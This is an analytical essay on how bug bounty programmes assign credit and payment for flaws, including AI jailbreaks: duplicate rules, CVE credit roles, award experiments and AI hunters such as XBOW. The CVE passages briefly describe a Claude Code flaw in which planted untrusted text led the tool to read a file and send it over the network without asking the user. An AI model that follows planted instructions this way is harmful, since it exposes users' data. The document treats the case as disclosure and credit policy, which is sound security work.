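Bug bounties that pay nothing for duplicate reports apply the priority rule to cash, and the economic reasoning behind the rule partly applies to them. A company cannot see how much time a hunter spent on its product, so it pays for results, and a hunter who waits may lose the money to someone else.

Copying is less of a problem in flaw reporting than in science if the first report stays private, because a second reporter cannot have copied a report that only the company has read. The argument for paying only the first reporter is therefore weak for a data leak that two people find and report in confidence. It is much stronger for a jailbreak already circulating on social media, where the second reporter, and possibly the first, may have copied it from a post.

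Even when reports are private, a company has reason to fear collusion. If it paid every finder in full, a hunter could tell nine friends about a flaw and the group could collect ten bounties. Under the duplicate rule, the company pays only for the first report, so the group gains nothing by filing more, and the company knows the most it will pay for any flaw.

The bigger difference is who learns about the finding. A scientist claims priority by publishing, so rivals know to stop working on the problem. A hunter claims a bounty by telling one company, and other hunters keep looking for the same flaw until the company fixes or announces it. If a flaw takes six months to train out of a model, the company can receive duplicate reports the whole time. Economists defend the priority rule as a way to share knowledge, but in a bounty programme it gives that knowledge to one company. A public list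 of known problems, described too vaguely to help an attacker, would prevent some of the duplicate work.

Hunters also lack the salary that makes the rule bearable for scientists. Someone who sends three truthful reports that all turn out to be duplicates is paid nothing for the work. People with savings or a full-time job can absorb this more easily, so the rule probably helps determine who can afford to hunt.

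### Ten hunters and two flaws

An example shows how the rule can redirect effort. Ten hunters each choose one of two flaws to look for. The easy flaw pays $1,000, and each hunter who looks for it has a 50% chance of finding it. The rare flaw pays $5,000, but each hunter has only a 5% chance.

If the company pays every finder, looking for the easy flaw earns each hunter 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 on average, and looking for the rare one earns 0.05 × $5,000 = $250. These amounts don't depend on how many others are looking, so all ten hunters look for the easy flaw and none look for the rare one.

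Now suppose that the company pays only the first finder, and that everyone who finds a flaw is equally likely to be first. If *n* hunters each have a probability *p* of finding it, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a reward of *R*, the search is worth

*R* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *n*

to each of them. This has the same form as Kitcher's calculation, in which a person's chance is the group's chance divided by its members.

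| Hunters on the same flaw | Easy flaw: value to each | Rare flaw: value to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $250 |
| 4 | $234 | $232 |
| 5 | $194 | $226 |
| 6 | $164 | $221 |
| 7 | $142 | $215 |
| 10 | $100 | $201 |

If all ten hunters search for the same flaw, the easy one is worth about $100 to each of them and the rare one about $200, so hunters move towards the rare flaw. They stop moving when four are on the easy flaw and six are on the rare one. A hunter who then left the easy flaw would become the seventh on the rare one and get $215 instead of $234. A hunter who left the rare flaw for the easy one would get $194 instead of $221.

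The company is better off under the priority rule than when it paid every finder. Its expected payout falls from $5,000 to about $2,260, and its chance of learning of the rare flaw rises from zero to 26%. Its chance of learning of the easy flaw drops from almost certain to 94%.

The priority rule splits the hunters between the two flaws only if the rewards are right. If the rare flaw paid less than about $2,000, all ten would stay with the easy one, because a 5% chance of the reward would be worth less than a tenth share of an almost certain $1,000. If the company instead paid every finder and raised the rare flaw's reward above $10,000, all ten would abandon the easy flaw. Higher rewards can draw hunters to a different flaw, but splitting them between flaws requires some form of competition for the money.

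Real hunters don't know these probabilities or how many rivals they have. Kitcher replies to a similar objection that researchers can often sense when too many people are using a method. At least some hunters seem to reason this way, such as the one who preferred unpaid programmes because their bugs were easier to find. The example also assumes that hunters are equally skilled and search independently. The assumption of independence matters a great deal once hunters use the same software.

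### What it costs to come second

The economic defence of the priority rule is based on the assumption that second place is worth nothing. Hill and Stein measured the value of second place in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive records the upload date but hides the structure until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later.

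Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects, in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could have seen a rival's version. The team that released its structure first won. Since the losing teams had also finished their work, the difference between winners' and losers' later outcomes mostly reflects how editors and readers treat novelty. The order of release was not strictly random, but it was hard to predict, and low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones.

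The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. On average, the loser received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas under a pure priority rule it would have received none. The losers' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and novices' later work received 34% fewer. The split also depended on reputation, which sociologists call the Matthew effect.

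Scientists overestimate both the penalty for being scooped and the risk of it. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the citation penalty at 59% and the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, when the true chance was about 3%. A reward system can therefore cause more anxiety, and perhaps more haste, than its penalties justify.

Hunters have better reason than biologists to be pessimistic, because a duplicate report usually does earn nothing. They can also salvage less of their work. A biologist who loses the race before finishing can add new analysis and publish a different paper, as many in the study did, but a hunter with a duplicate has a report that the company doesn't need and may not let anyone else see.

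### Haste

If only the first finder gets credit, people may stop checking their work sooner. Darwin made the same complaint about the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species, which he said put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this in the same archive, which scores every structure on how well the model fits the experimental data. To estimate how much each structure would matter to other scientists, they predicted its citations from features visible beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Researchers finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

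Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls for more important proteins only because those proteins are harder to work out. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide range of proteins and who care less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply for these groups, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be competitive.

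Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a whole new experiment, which cost more than letting the first team take its time would have. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

Careful work on an AI flaw means measuring how often the behaviour occurs, testing for it on several versions of the model, and ruling out ordinary error. A hunter who spends two days on this may lose the bounty to someone who sends a screenshot in ten minutes. Requiring good evidence before recognising a claim reduces this problem. A programme could also date the claim from a short first notice and allow a week for the measurements, though hunters would then file notices for unconfirmed flaws.

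Haste can also be useful. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a rough report today may be worth more than a thorough one next week, whereas a protein structure can usually wait. So the evidence from biology against racing applies most to flaws that are hard to measure and not yet being exploited.

### The value of a second report

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, disputes the premise that a second success adds little. He argues that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If many published results are wrong, a second team that gets the same answer provides valuable evidence, yet the priority rule gives that team little or no credit and so systematically discourages replication.

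Strevens's premise holds fairly well for ordinary software, where triagers can often confirm a bug themselves by following the reporter's steps. It is weaker for AI models, whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. If a flaw appears in one attempt out of ten, a triager who makes five attempts has a 59% chance of missing it. If a second report prompts the triager to make ten attempts instead, that chance falls to 35%. The second reporter's own successes are further evidence, provided that the two reporters worked independently.

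A duplicate also shows that more than one person can find the flaw, which makes it more urgent to fix. Duplicates can also suggest how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. Likewise, if one tester finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 25, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. The two have found 35 between them, so about 15 remain. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which would make this an underestimate, but a developer who discards duplicates can't make the estimate.

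The rule deters hunters from reporting a flaw when they suspect that someone else already has. It doesn't prevent all duplicate reports, because hunters normally find out that they are second only after they have reported. They are most likely to suspect an earlier report when the flaw is obvious and the model is popular, and if everyone assumes that somebody else has reported it, perhaps nobody will.

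### When two jailbreaks are the same flaw

A priority rule needs a way to decide whether two findings are the same, which is difficult even in science. Gross, in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, argues that there is no objective moment of discovery and that scientists decide afterwards what counted as a discovery, from how they read the articles. His example is the dispute between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over the discovery of TRF, a brain hormone.

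With jailbreaks, a triager could compare at least four things, each of which creates its own difficulty.

| Two reports are duplicates if they share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The same wording | One person can reword a prompt twenty times and claim twenty bounties |
| The same technique | Triagers have to agree on where one technique ends and the next begins |
| The same forbidden answer | The first success on a topic closes it to everyone, however different their methods |
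| The same fix | Nobody knows until the developer has changed the model |

Comparing fixes is the most defensible way to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, because it tests what the developer needs to know. The developer could replay both prompts after fixing the first flaw. If the second prompt still works, its finder has shown something new and deserves credit. However, this delays payment, and a retrained model may refuse both prompts for unrelated reasons. Software that compares reports by meaning would group similar prompts but could not tell whether those prompts exploit the same weakness.

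How a company identifies duplicates matters more when a jailbreak is universal. Suppose ten people have each reported a jailbreak for a different forbidden question, and an eleventh reports a single jailbreak that works on all ten. If the company compares forbidden answers, the most serious report counts as a duplicate of all ten earlier ones. If the company accepts the universal jailbreak first, it could reject every narrower report as a duplicate until it has a fix, including reports of jailbreaks that rely on a different weakness and would still work after the fix.

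In science, other scientists usually decide whether two findings are the same. In a bounty programme the company decides, and it saves money whenever it calls two reports the same. The second reporter cannot read the first report, and so cannot tell an honest rejection from a dishonest one. A company could reassure reporters by giving them the date and a brief description of the earlier report.

### One attack, several companies

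The priority rule also depends on a shared record of who was first. Journals provide one in science, but each AI developer keeps its own private queue of reports. Suppose Ana finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models and reports it to one of them on Monday. Ben finds it independently and reports it to the other four on Tuesday. Ana found it first, but Ben gets the credit at four of the five companies because he filed more reports.

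A shared form such as FLARE-AI could help by sending Ana's report to all five companies with the same timestamp. The coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed could keep the common record. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as the same flaw, and a company that accepts jailbreak reports would have to work with others that exclude them.

There is also a case for all five companies to pay Ana a bounty, since each has learned about a danger to its own users. This would give hunters more reason to look for attacks that work on many models, which also endanger more people. But if Ana tested only one model and Ben showed that the attack works on the other four, Ana could get credit for the technique and Ben for identifying the other affected systems. Scientists might similarly credit one person with a theory and another with confirming it.

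### When everyone runs the same tool

Merton thought shared tools make it likely that several people will discover the same thing independently, and AI systems that search for flaws are an extreme case. Most flaw hunters already work with AI, and if hundreds of them use the same tool on the same model, many will get the same result within days.

The ten-hunter example assumed that each person's search was independent. Suppose instead that all ten use identical software, so that either everyone who looks for a flaw finds it or nobody does. The rare flaw then has a 5% chance of discovery however many people look for it. If all ten looked for the same flaw, each would earn an average of $50 from the easy one or $25 from the rare one. The hunters would settle with seven on the easy flaw and three on the rare one, compared with four on the easy flaw and six on the rare one when searches were independent.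 The company's chance of learning of the rare flaw would fall from 26% to 5%.

Duplicates are also harder to interpret when hunters use identical software. If ten hunters searched independently for one flaw, about 80% of valid reports would be duplicates for the easy flaw and 20% for the rare one, so a high rate would suggest that the flaw was easy to find. With identical software, nine of every ten reports are duplicates in both cases, and ten matching reports do not provide ten independent confirmations.

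Real tools are less uniform than this, because the same AI model can take a different path each time and skilled users direct it differently. Developers publish little about how many of their AI flaw reports are duplicates, so it is hard to say how close real programmes are to either extreme. Either way, it is sensible and inexpensive for a developer to run the common tools itself before opening a bounty and exclude the flaws they find, so that outsiders earn money only for flaws those tools miss.

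### Ways to share credit

Some journals have deliberately weakened the priority rule. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* uses the term "scoop protection" for a policy at *eLife* and the PLoS journals, which will still consider a paper for a limited time after a rival has published the same result. Hill and Stein see these grace periods as an attempt to give the second team more credit, apparently in response to worries about rushed work.

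A bounty programme could do something similar by dividing a fixed reward equally among everyone who independently reports a flaw within, say, two weeks. In the ten-hunter example, this would leave every figure in the table of values unchanged. The company would pay the same total and each hunter's average share would be the same as under the priority rule, so the hunters would divide themselves between the two flaws in the same way. This would preserve the spread of effort that Kitcher and Strevens value without giving the whole reward to the first finder.

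Sharing the reward would reduce hunters' risk, however. If four people look for the easy flaw, each has a 23% chance of winning $1,000 under the priority rule. If they share the reward, each has a 50% chance of being paid, and those who are paid receive about $470 on average. Within the two weeks, nobody gains by reporting an hour sooner, so hunters have time to check their work.

Equal shares have two drawbacks. A hunter could claim extra shares through a second account or a friend, which the priority rule prevents. People might also work less hard. KEI's *Annotated Bibliography of Articles and Books on Innovation Prizes* summarises an experiment by Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012), in which participants consistently made more effort when the winner took all than when the organisers divided the prize in proportion to performance. The result suggests that equal shares would also reduce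 effort somewhat, although they are not the same as proportional prizes.

The company could instead pay the first finder in full and give a small fixed fee to the first person who independently confirms the flaw. The small fee limits the cost of collusion and pays for the evidence needed to establish a probabilistic flaw. It would be most useful when the triager cannot easily reproduce the behaviour, and of little use for a leak that anyone can verify in a minute. If no money is available, the company can still name every independent finder in an advisory. Adding a name costs almost nothing, though each finder may value the credit less when the list is long.

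## Named credit, halls of fame and rankings

Companies publicly name reporters in three ways that people often confuse. Attribution links a person to a particular flaw. A hall of fame lists people the company thanks. A ranking orders people by points.

*CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database OSV, credits a HackerOne user called wunderwuzzi23 with finding a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An attacker could make the tool read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. The entry is public, so anyone can see what wunderwuzzi23 found and how severe it was.

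A hall of fame usually gives readers less information. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Hall of Fame* lists names, profile links and months, but almost nothing about the findings. Someone who found a leak of student records would look the same there as someone who found a missing security setting. Organisations that pay nothing can still thank reporters. freeCodeCamp, a coding site, offers no bounties, but its *Responsible Disclosure* page names reporters and gives advisory numbers for some of them, which makes those entries attributions too. Adobe uses its hall of fame to celebrate top performers, so it is partly a ranking.

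The ranking in Bugcrowd's *Redesigned Leaderboard Experience* lists the top 100 hunters with their points and number of valid reports. It shows how much each hunter has found but not what they found, and it gives hunters a reason to look for whatever earns the most points.

### How a CVE record names people

A CVE record that names the finder is the standard mark of credit in software security, but the format doesn't require a name. According to the CVE Program, a record needs an ID number, the affected products and versions, and public references, while many other fields are optional.

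If a record does name people, it can give each of them a role. lmodel's *Enum* page, which documents the credit types, includes these:

| Role | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Finder | Identified the vulnerability |
| Reporter | Told the vendor or a numbering authority about it |
| Analyst | Checked that it was real, or how severe it was |
| Coordinator | Organised the response |
| Remediation developer, reviewer or verifier | Prepared, reviewed or tested the fix |
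| Tool | Software that helped to find it |

Listing the finder and reporter separately helps when one person reports a flaw that another discovered. Suppose Lena posts a flaw online and Tom reports it to the company. The record can name Lena as finder and Tom as reporter, so Tom can be honest about where he got it and still receive some credit. But the company hears only from Tom, so the separate roles don't help Lena if he doesn't mention her.

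CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers and write the records. Many vendors, including OpenAI, are authorities for their own products, so the company that made a flawed product often decides whether the flaw gets a record.

### Why most model flaws cannot earn a CVE record

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and most problems on its own servers from CVE records. It also excludes hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, and directs people who report these to other channels. A security flaw must be exploitable and important to get a record. Misconfigurations, informational findings and improvements to a second line of defence do not qualify.

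| Finding | CVE record | Public credit under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw in an app that users install | Generally yes | On request, in the advisory, release notes and CVE page |
| Leak of customers' data from OpenAI's servers | Generally no | On request, if OpenAI publishes an advisory or release notes |
| Jailbreak | No | None |

Reporters who ask for credit can also have their employer named. OpenAI often reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed the flaw, and tells the reporter the number. The reporter then has some evidence of the work before the details are public, though other people can confirm little from the number until OpenAI publishes the record.

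Most flaws in OpenAI's hosted models fall under both exclusions, because they concern the model's behaviour and the model runs on a server. If OpenAI stopped excluding jailbreaks, the rule about servers would still exclude most of these flaws. That rule would not exclude a model that people download and run themselves, but a harmful answer from it would still not count as a security vulnerability under the CVE programme's definition.

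The rule about servers makes sense because a CVE record helps users work out whether they need to update their software, and when a company fixes its own server, users have nothing to update. Credit for the finder is a by-product of this system. A developer that wanted to give similar credit for model flaws would need some other public record, such as a numbered list of safety problems it has fixed.

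Where a flaw in a model can't get a CVE record, a researcher who wants one for a job application has a reason to study the software around the model instead. To reliably exploit the Claude Code flaw that wunderwuzzi23 reported, for example, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's input, as in a prompt injection. But the CVE record is for an overly broad list of commands that the tool treated as safe, which Anthropic could correct in a new version. The model's tendency to follow planted instructions has no CVE record of its own.

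### What Anthropic and Google offer

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to name reporters, with their permission, in any public disclosure it chooses to make. OpenAI names only those who ask, so a newcomer who doesn't know to ask may not be credited. Neither company credits reporters if it publishes nothing.

In practice, Anthropic does name people who report flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) reproduces an advisory in which Anthropic thanked Adam Chester of the security firm SpecterOps, and it has also thanked wunderwuzzi23. Naming the employer helps a firm that sells security services. Both flaws were in Claude Code, which users install. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports at a separate email address, but the policy promising attribution does not cover them.

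Under the rules Anthropic published in May 2026 for its HackerOne bounty, anyone who submits a report declares that they are the "rightful author of the underlying work". Someone who submits another person's finding as their own breaks this rule, though Anthropic may never find out. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, the flaws that people copy most freely, so the declaration doesn't cover them. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and pays for some only in occasional private campaigns.

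Google relies more on rankings. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reported that it had paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its bounty programmes, and directed readers to its leaderboard to see who they were. When Google launched its current site for hunters, Security Magazine reported that it would have badges and a leaderboard for each country. A hunter who can't rank high worldwide may still be able to lead a national leaderboard. Google also said that almost 20 people who had reported vulnerabilities later joined the team that runs its bounties.

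### Experiments with awards that carry no money

The best evidence on whether recognition changes what people do comes from Wikipedia, where researchers gave awards at random. Comparing reporters who received recognition with those who didn't would not isolate its effect, because the first group probably did better work to begin with. These policies don't show the effect either, and hunters' low rating of reputation is only a survey answer.

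Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, studied "barnstars", badges that Wikipedia editors post on each other's pages. They ranked 144,120 active editors of the English Wikipedia by number of edits and kept the top 1%. They removed anyone who already had a barnstar or special administrative powers, and drew 200 people at random from the rest. They gave half of them a barnstar and counted everyone's edits for 90 days.

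The study reports that the award raised the median editor's output by 60%. Compared with the 30 days before the experiment, median output was 2.94 times as high for editors who received the award and 2.21 times as high for those who didn't, a difference of only 33%. The 60% figure is correct if both numbers include the output from those first 30 days, because subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21, and 1.94 is 60% more than 1.21. Either way, the difference was large and unlikely to be due to chance. Nineteen people stopped editing altogether, only five of whom had received the award.

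These were some of the most committed volunteers on the site. In a 2014 follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt also gave barnstars to less prolific editors, all still among the most active tenth. The award increased work only among the top 1%. Less active editors who received one were more likely to leave than those who did not.

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, found a better result for newcomers. She worked with a group of respected editors to create an official award on the German-language Wikipedia, the "Edelweiss with Star". Each month for 11 months, she removed vandals, advertisers and people who had barely edited from the list of new contributors, which left about 370, and chose 150 of them at random to receive the award. She posted it on their pages and added their pseudonyms to a public list of winners. In the end, she compared 1,617 winners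 with 2,390 newcomers who had not received the award.

| Share of newcomers active | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
| In the next month, in any way | 42% | 35% |
| In the next month, on articles | 36% | 32% |
| In the next month, in discussions | 19% | 13% |
| In the fourth quarter afterwards | 26% | 23% |
| In the fifth quarter afterwards | 21% | 20% |

The difference in the fifth quarter could easily be chance, but an effect that lasts a year is impressive for a picture and a short message. The award can't have done much for the winners' careers, since they used pseudonyms they had only recently adopted. Only 5.8% copied the award to their main profile page, which suggests that few wanted to show it off, although some may have thought doing so would seem boastful. Gallus thinks the award made people feel part of the community, and mentions recognition and status as other possible reasons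 for the effect.

It is not clear why newcomers responded well to one award when less active editors in the other study responded badly to theirs. The reason may be that the newcomers received a formal honour from a named committee, while the other editors received a badge from a stranger. Newcomers may also need encouragement more than editors who have already settled into a modest level of activity. Gallus warns against relying on a single surprising experiment. She calculates that someone who gave such awards a 5% chance of working should raise that to only about 51% after seeing her result.

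### How far the Wikipedia results apply to flaw reports

Wikipedia editors resemble people who attack chatbots for fun more than they resemble bounty hunters. They are unpaid, and many work under a pseudonym in front of fellow enthusiasts. The results are weaker evidence about bounty hunters, who can earn money for finding flaws. They may not apply to all volunteers either. Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?* raises the possibility that Wikipedia attracts people who care unusually about recognition, in which case awards might do less for work that is harder to see. Private reports to a developer are among the hardest kinds of volunteer work to see.

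Gallus's awards also came as a surprise. A hall of fame is announced in advance, like the certificate that reduced nursery-school children's interest in drawing. A developer that wants to copy Gallus would do better to send an unannounced thank-you message after someone's first valid report than to advertise a badge.

All three experiments measured whether recognition led existing contributors to do more. They don't show whether it attracts new contributors or changes which flaws people look for. They also provide no evidence about honesty, because Gallus removed vandals before choosing the winners, and the winners did not have to claim anything to receive the award.

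A developer could run the same experiment on its own reporters. It would still name everyone who wanted credit, and would send an extra public message of thanks to a random half of those who had just made their first valid report. It would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the first row of the table. Google paid little more than 700 researchers in all of 2025, and many of them had presumably reported before. A bounty platform that runs hundreds of programmes could recruit enough people much faster.

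### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton argued that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much are given more. Judges may rate work more highly because of the name on it. Early credit may also bring money, invitations and time, which allow a person to do better work. Both processes favour people who had an early success, but only the first involves a mistake about the work itself.

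The first barnstar experiment provides some evidence that prestige attracts further recognition. Twelve of the 100 editors given an experimental award later received an award from someone else, compared with two of the 100 who weren't given one. The twelve had not been noticeably more productive than the other award winners before their next award arrived. Because Restivo and van de Rijt had given out the experimental awards at random, they concluded that the later ones came from greater prestige, not better work. However, twelve people are too few to rule out a modest difference in output, and edit counts don't measure quality.

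The evidence is weaker for bug bounties. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports about ordinary software. Using software that compares the meaning of texts, they found 259 pairs of reports that described the same kind of weakness in nearly the same way but had different outcomes.

| Which reporter had the better outcome | Pairs | Share |
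|---|---|---|
| The one with the higher reputation | 155 | 60% |
| The one with the lower reputation | 66 | 25% |
| Neither, as their reputations were equal | 38 | 15% |

Excluding ties, the reporter with the higher reputation did better in 70% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if reputation were unrelated to the outcome.

Reviewer bias is only one possible explanation when similar reports get different decisions, because the reports may concern different companies. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which two hunters reported the same weakness with similar proof. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from a hunter with 8,342 reputation points. Kubernetes, a software project, rejected the one from a hunter with 44 points, saying that an attacker could not use the weakness on its site to change anything sensitive. If that was true, both decisions were right.

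A report's outcome also changes the reporter's reputation, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. HackerOne adds 7 points to a reporter's reputation for a report that leads to a fix and subtracts 5 for one it labels "not applicable". Suppose two hunters with identical records send the same report to different companies. If one report leads to a fix and the other is labeled "not applicable", the hunters end up 12 points apart. A researcher who looks up their profiles afterwards will count the pair as a case in which the hunter with the higher reputation did better, even though their reputations were equal when the companies decided.

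A second test by Zheng and colleagues has a similar weakness. They trained a language model to predict outcomes from the text of a report, then looked at the reports it predicted reviewers would reject. Reviewers had accepted 59% of those from hunters with above-median reputations and 31% of those from the rest. Reviewers may have been more lenient toward hunters with better reputations, but experienced hunters may also attach better videos and screenshots, which the model was not given, or be right more often. To separate these explanations, a platform could hide reporters' names from a random half of its reviewers.

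Reviewers who are short of time may have good reason to consider reputation. If 80% of one hunter's past reports were valid and 10% of another's, it makes sense to read the first hunter's new report first. Reviewers are probably more tempted to rely on reputation with AI models, because when they can't reproduce a behaviour, they have to decide whether to believe the person who reported it. Nobody seems to have tested whether reputation matters more for model flaws than for other flaws.

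### Points, penalties and closed doors

The points system itself affects which reports people send. If a hunter thinks that a report has a probability *p* of leading to a fix and will otherwise be "not applicable", the expected change in reputation is

7*p* − 5(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%. This discourages wild guesses. It also discourages some truthful reports. Take the flaw that appears in one attempt out of ten, which a triager who tries five times has a 41% chance of seeing. Even if the developer would fix it once its triager had seen it, an honest hunter who reports it can expect to lose a fraction of a point. A reviewer who labelled the report "informative" instead would cost the hunter nothing, so that label is a better choice for a claim that the triager could not confirm.

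Losing points matters because programmes use them to decide who can submit reports. Node.js, a widely used software project, received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January and found that they took time away from real security work. It now requires reporters to have a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of how often a person's past reports were valid. Newcomers can still submit a limited number of reports, and people below the minimum can contact the team through a chat channel.

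GitHub (2026) uses past success to decide who can earn the most. Its VIP programme pays from $1,000 for a low-severity finding to $30,000 or more for a critical one. To qualify, a hunter needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub says it wants to reward better reports rather than more of them, although the option to qualify with seven low-severity findings favours persistence. GitHub has deliberately created the second form of the Matthew effect. The programme gives experienced hunters a reason to stay and protect their record, but two people who find the same flaw can earn different amounts because of their earlier findings.

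If developers used similar gates for model flaws, they would probably lose many of the people best placed to notice bad advice or failures in less common languages. These people may find one important flaw and never build a record. An open route that allows a few attempts, as at Node.js, keeps some of them.

### An AI system at the top of the ranking

In June 2025, XBOW, an AI system made by a company of the same name, reached first place in HackerOne's United States ranking. The company's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as a fully autonomous tester of ordinary software and reports nearly 1,060 submitted vulnerabilities. Programmes had fixed 130 of these and accepted another 303 as real. Of the rest, 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative, 36 were not applicable and 158 awaited a decision. The company also wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission, which doesn't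 fit these figures.

XBOW's staff built a scoring system to choose promising targets, helped to interpret each programme's rules, and reviewed every finding before it went out, as HackerOne requires. One programme expelled XBOW because the programme did not allow automatic scanners.

Many people doubted that XBOW's first place meant as much as it seemed to. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* quotes Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, as saying that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, disputed that its findings were shallow. By XBOW's count, programmes had rated a third of its findings over the previous 90 days as high or critical and 59% as medium.

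The ranking used total reputation, which rises with every accepted report, so a machine that works all night can pass a person who finds fewer but more serious flaws. Averages do not reward volume in this way. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* emphasises two of them, Signal for accuracy and Impact for severity. A weakness of averages is that a hunter who has made one excellent report can keep a perfect score by not submitting any more.

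From 5 August 2025, HackerOne ranked individuals and "AI-powered collectives" separately. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW is a company with several people and venture funding behind it, and that AI alone did not set it apart, since many hackers use AI. The division is therefore mainly between companies and individuals, and a single hunter who runs equally powerful software can still compete against people who use none.

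Later that month Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, announced that the system had also reached first place worldwide for the second quarter, and that XBOW would stop trying to climb the ranking. The company had proved its point and wanted to concentrate on customers. De Moor had told CyberScoop that the bounties earned less than the system cost to run. XBOW had other reasons to take part, such as testing and improving its software, but a public ranking was clearly valuable to a young company selling a product. Individual hunters may care little about rank for its own sake, but a company can use it as advertising and may lose interest after reaching first place.

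### Who deserves credit for a flaw that an AI system found

Early in 2025, HackerOne decided who gets paid when an AI system finds a flaw. Under the rules Prins set out in *Welcome, Hackbots*, a human expert must confirm an AI system's findings before submitting them. The person who operates the system is responsible for its conduct and collects the bounty. According to HackerOne, autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports by the end of the year.

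Credit is harder to assign when an AI model helps find a flaw, because several parties contribute. Suppose Priya uses a company's model to search a program for vulnerabilities overnight, and it finds one. She checks it and reports it to the program's vendor. Priya chose the target and can answer the vendor's questions, but the model did the searching, and the company that trained it spent far more on the discovery than she did.

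The roles in a CVE record are a reasonable way to divide the credit. Priya would be listed as finder and reporter, and the model, with its version, as the tool. Credit can encourage Priya to do this again, and a bad report can damage her reputation, but neither is true of the software. Naming the model is still useful because the vendor then knows that anyone else with the same model could find the same flaw. The company that made the model has a weaker claim to credit, much as a microscope maker is not an author of the papers that biologists write using it. If the company runs the search itself, it should get the credit as the operator.

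Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that the company labels reports that originate from AI and that a human researcher has generally confirmed each one. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and its findings had led to 230 CVE records in about a year. Six outside security firms check many of the findings and write the reports, so a CVE record could name one of them as the analyst. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so nobody gets public credit.

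Anthropic also has a way to establish priority without revealing a flaw. It publishes a hash of each finding, which is a code calculated from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. The dates in the list come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash, so only the date the hash first appeared in public is firm evidence. Human reporters could also publish a hash before they write to several companies, which would have helped Ana prove that she found her jailbreak before Ben. But a hash proves only that someone had the text by a certain date, and a person who copied a jailbreak can hash it too.

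Large numbers of findings made with AI will make some forms of credit less valuable. Gallus points out that awards depend on rarity for their value. A dozen CVE records used to be good evidence of skill, but they are weaker evidence if someone can get them in a week with a model that anyone can rent. Employers and invitation-only programmes may then give more weight to what a person found than to how often their name appears, which would favour attribution over rankings and bare lists of names.

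Hunters also need to be able to disclose that they used AI without being penalized. If findings made with AI counted for less, hunters who didn't disclose it would keep full credit. Prins, in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, advises companies to hold AI systems to the same standard as people and judge each report by its quality, however the hunter produced it. Hunters would have little reason to leave a "tool" field blank if it had no effect on points or payment.

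## Cash bounties: what they buy and what they leave out

A bug bounty has a price table, a scope and a judge, almost always the company that owns the product. The table lists what the company will pay for each kind of flaw, and the judge decides how much of that price a report earns. Google's tables, for example, give only maximum rewards. Reviewers then add bonuses or make deductions based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

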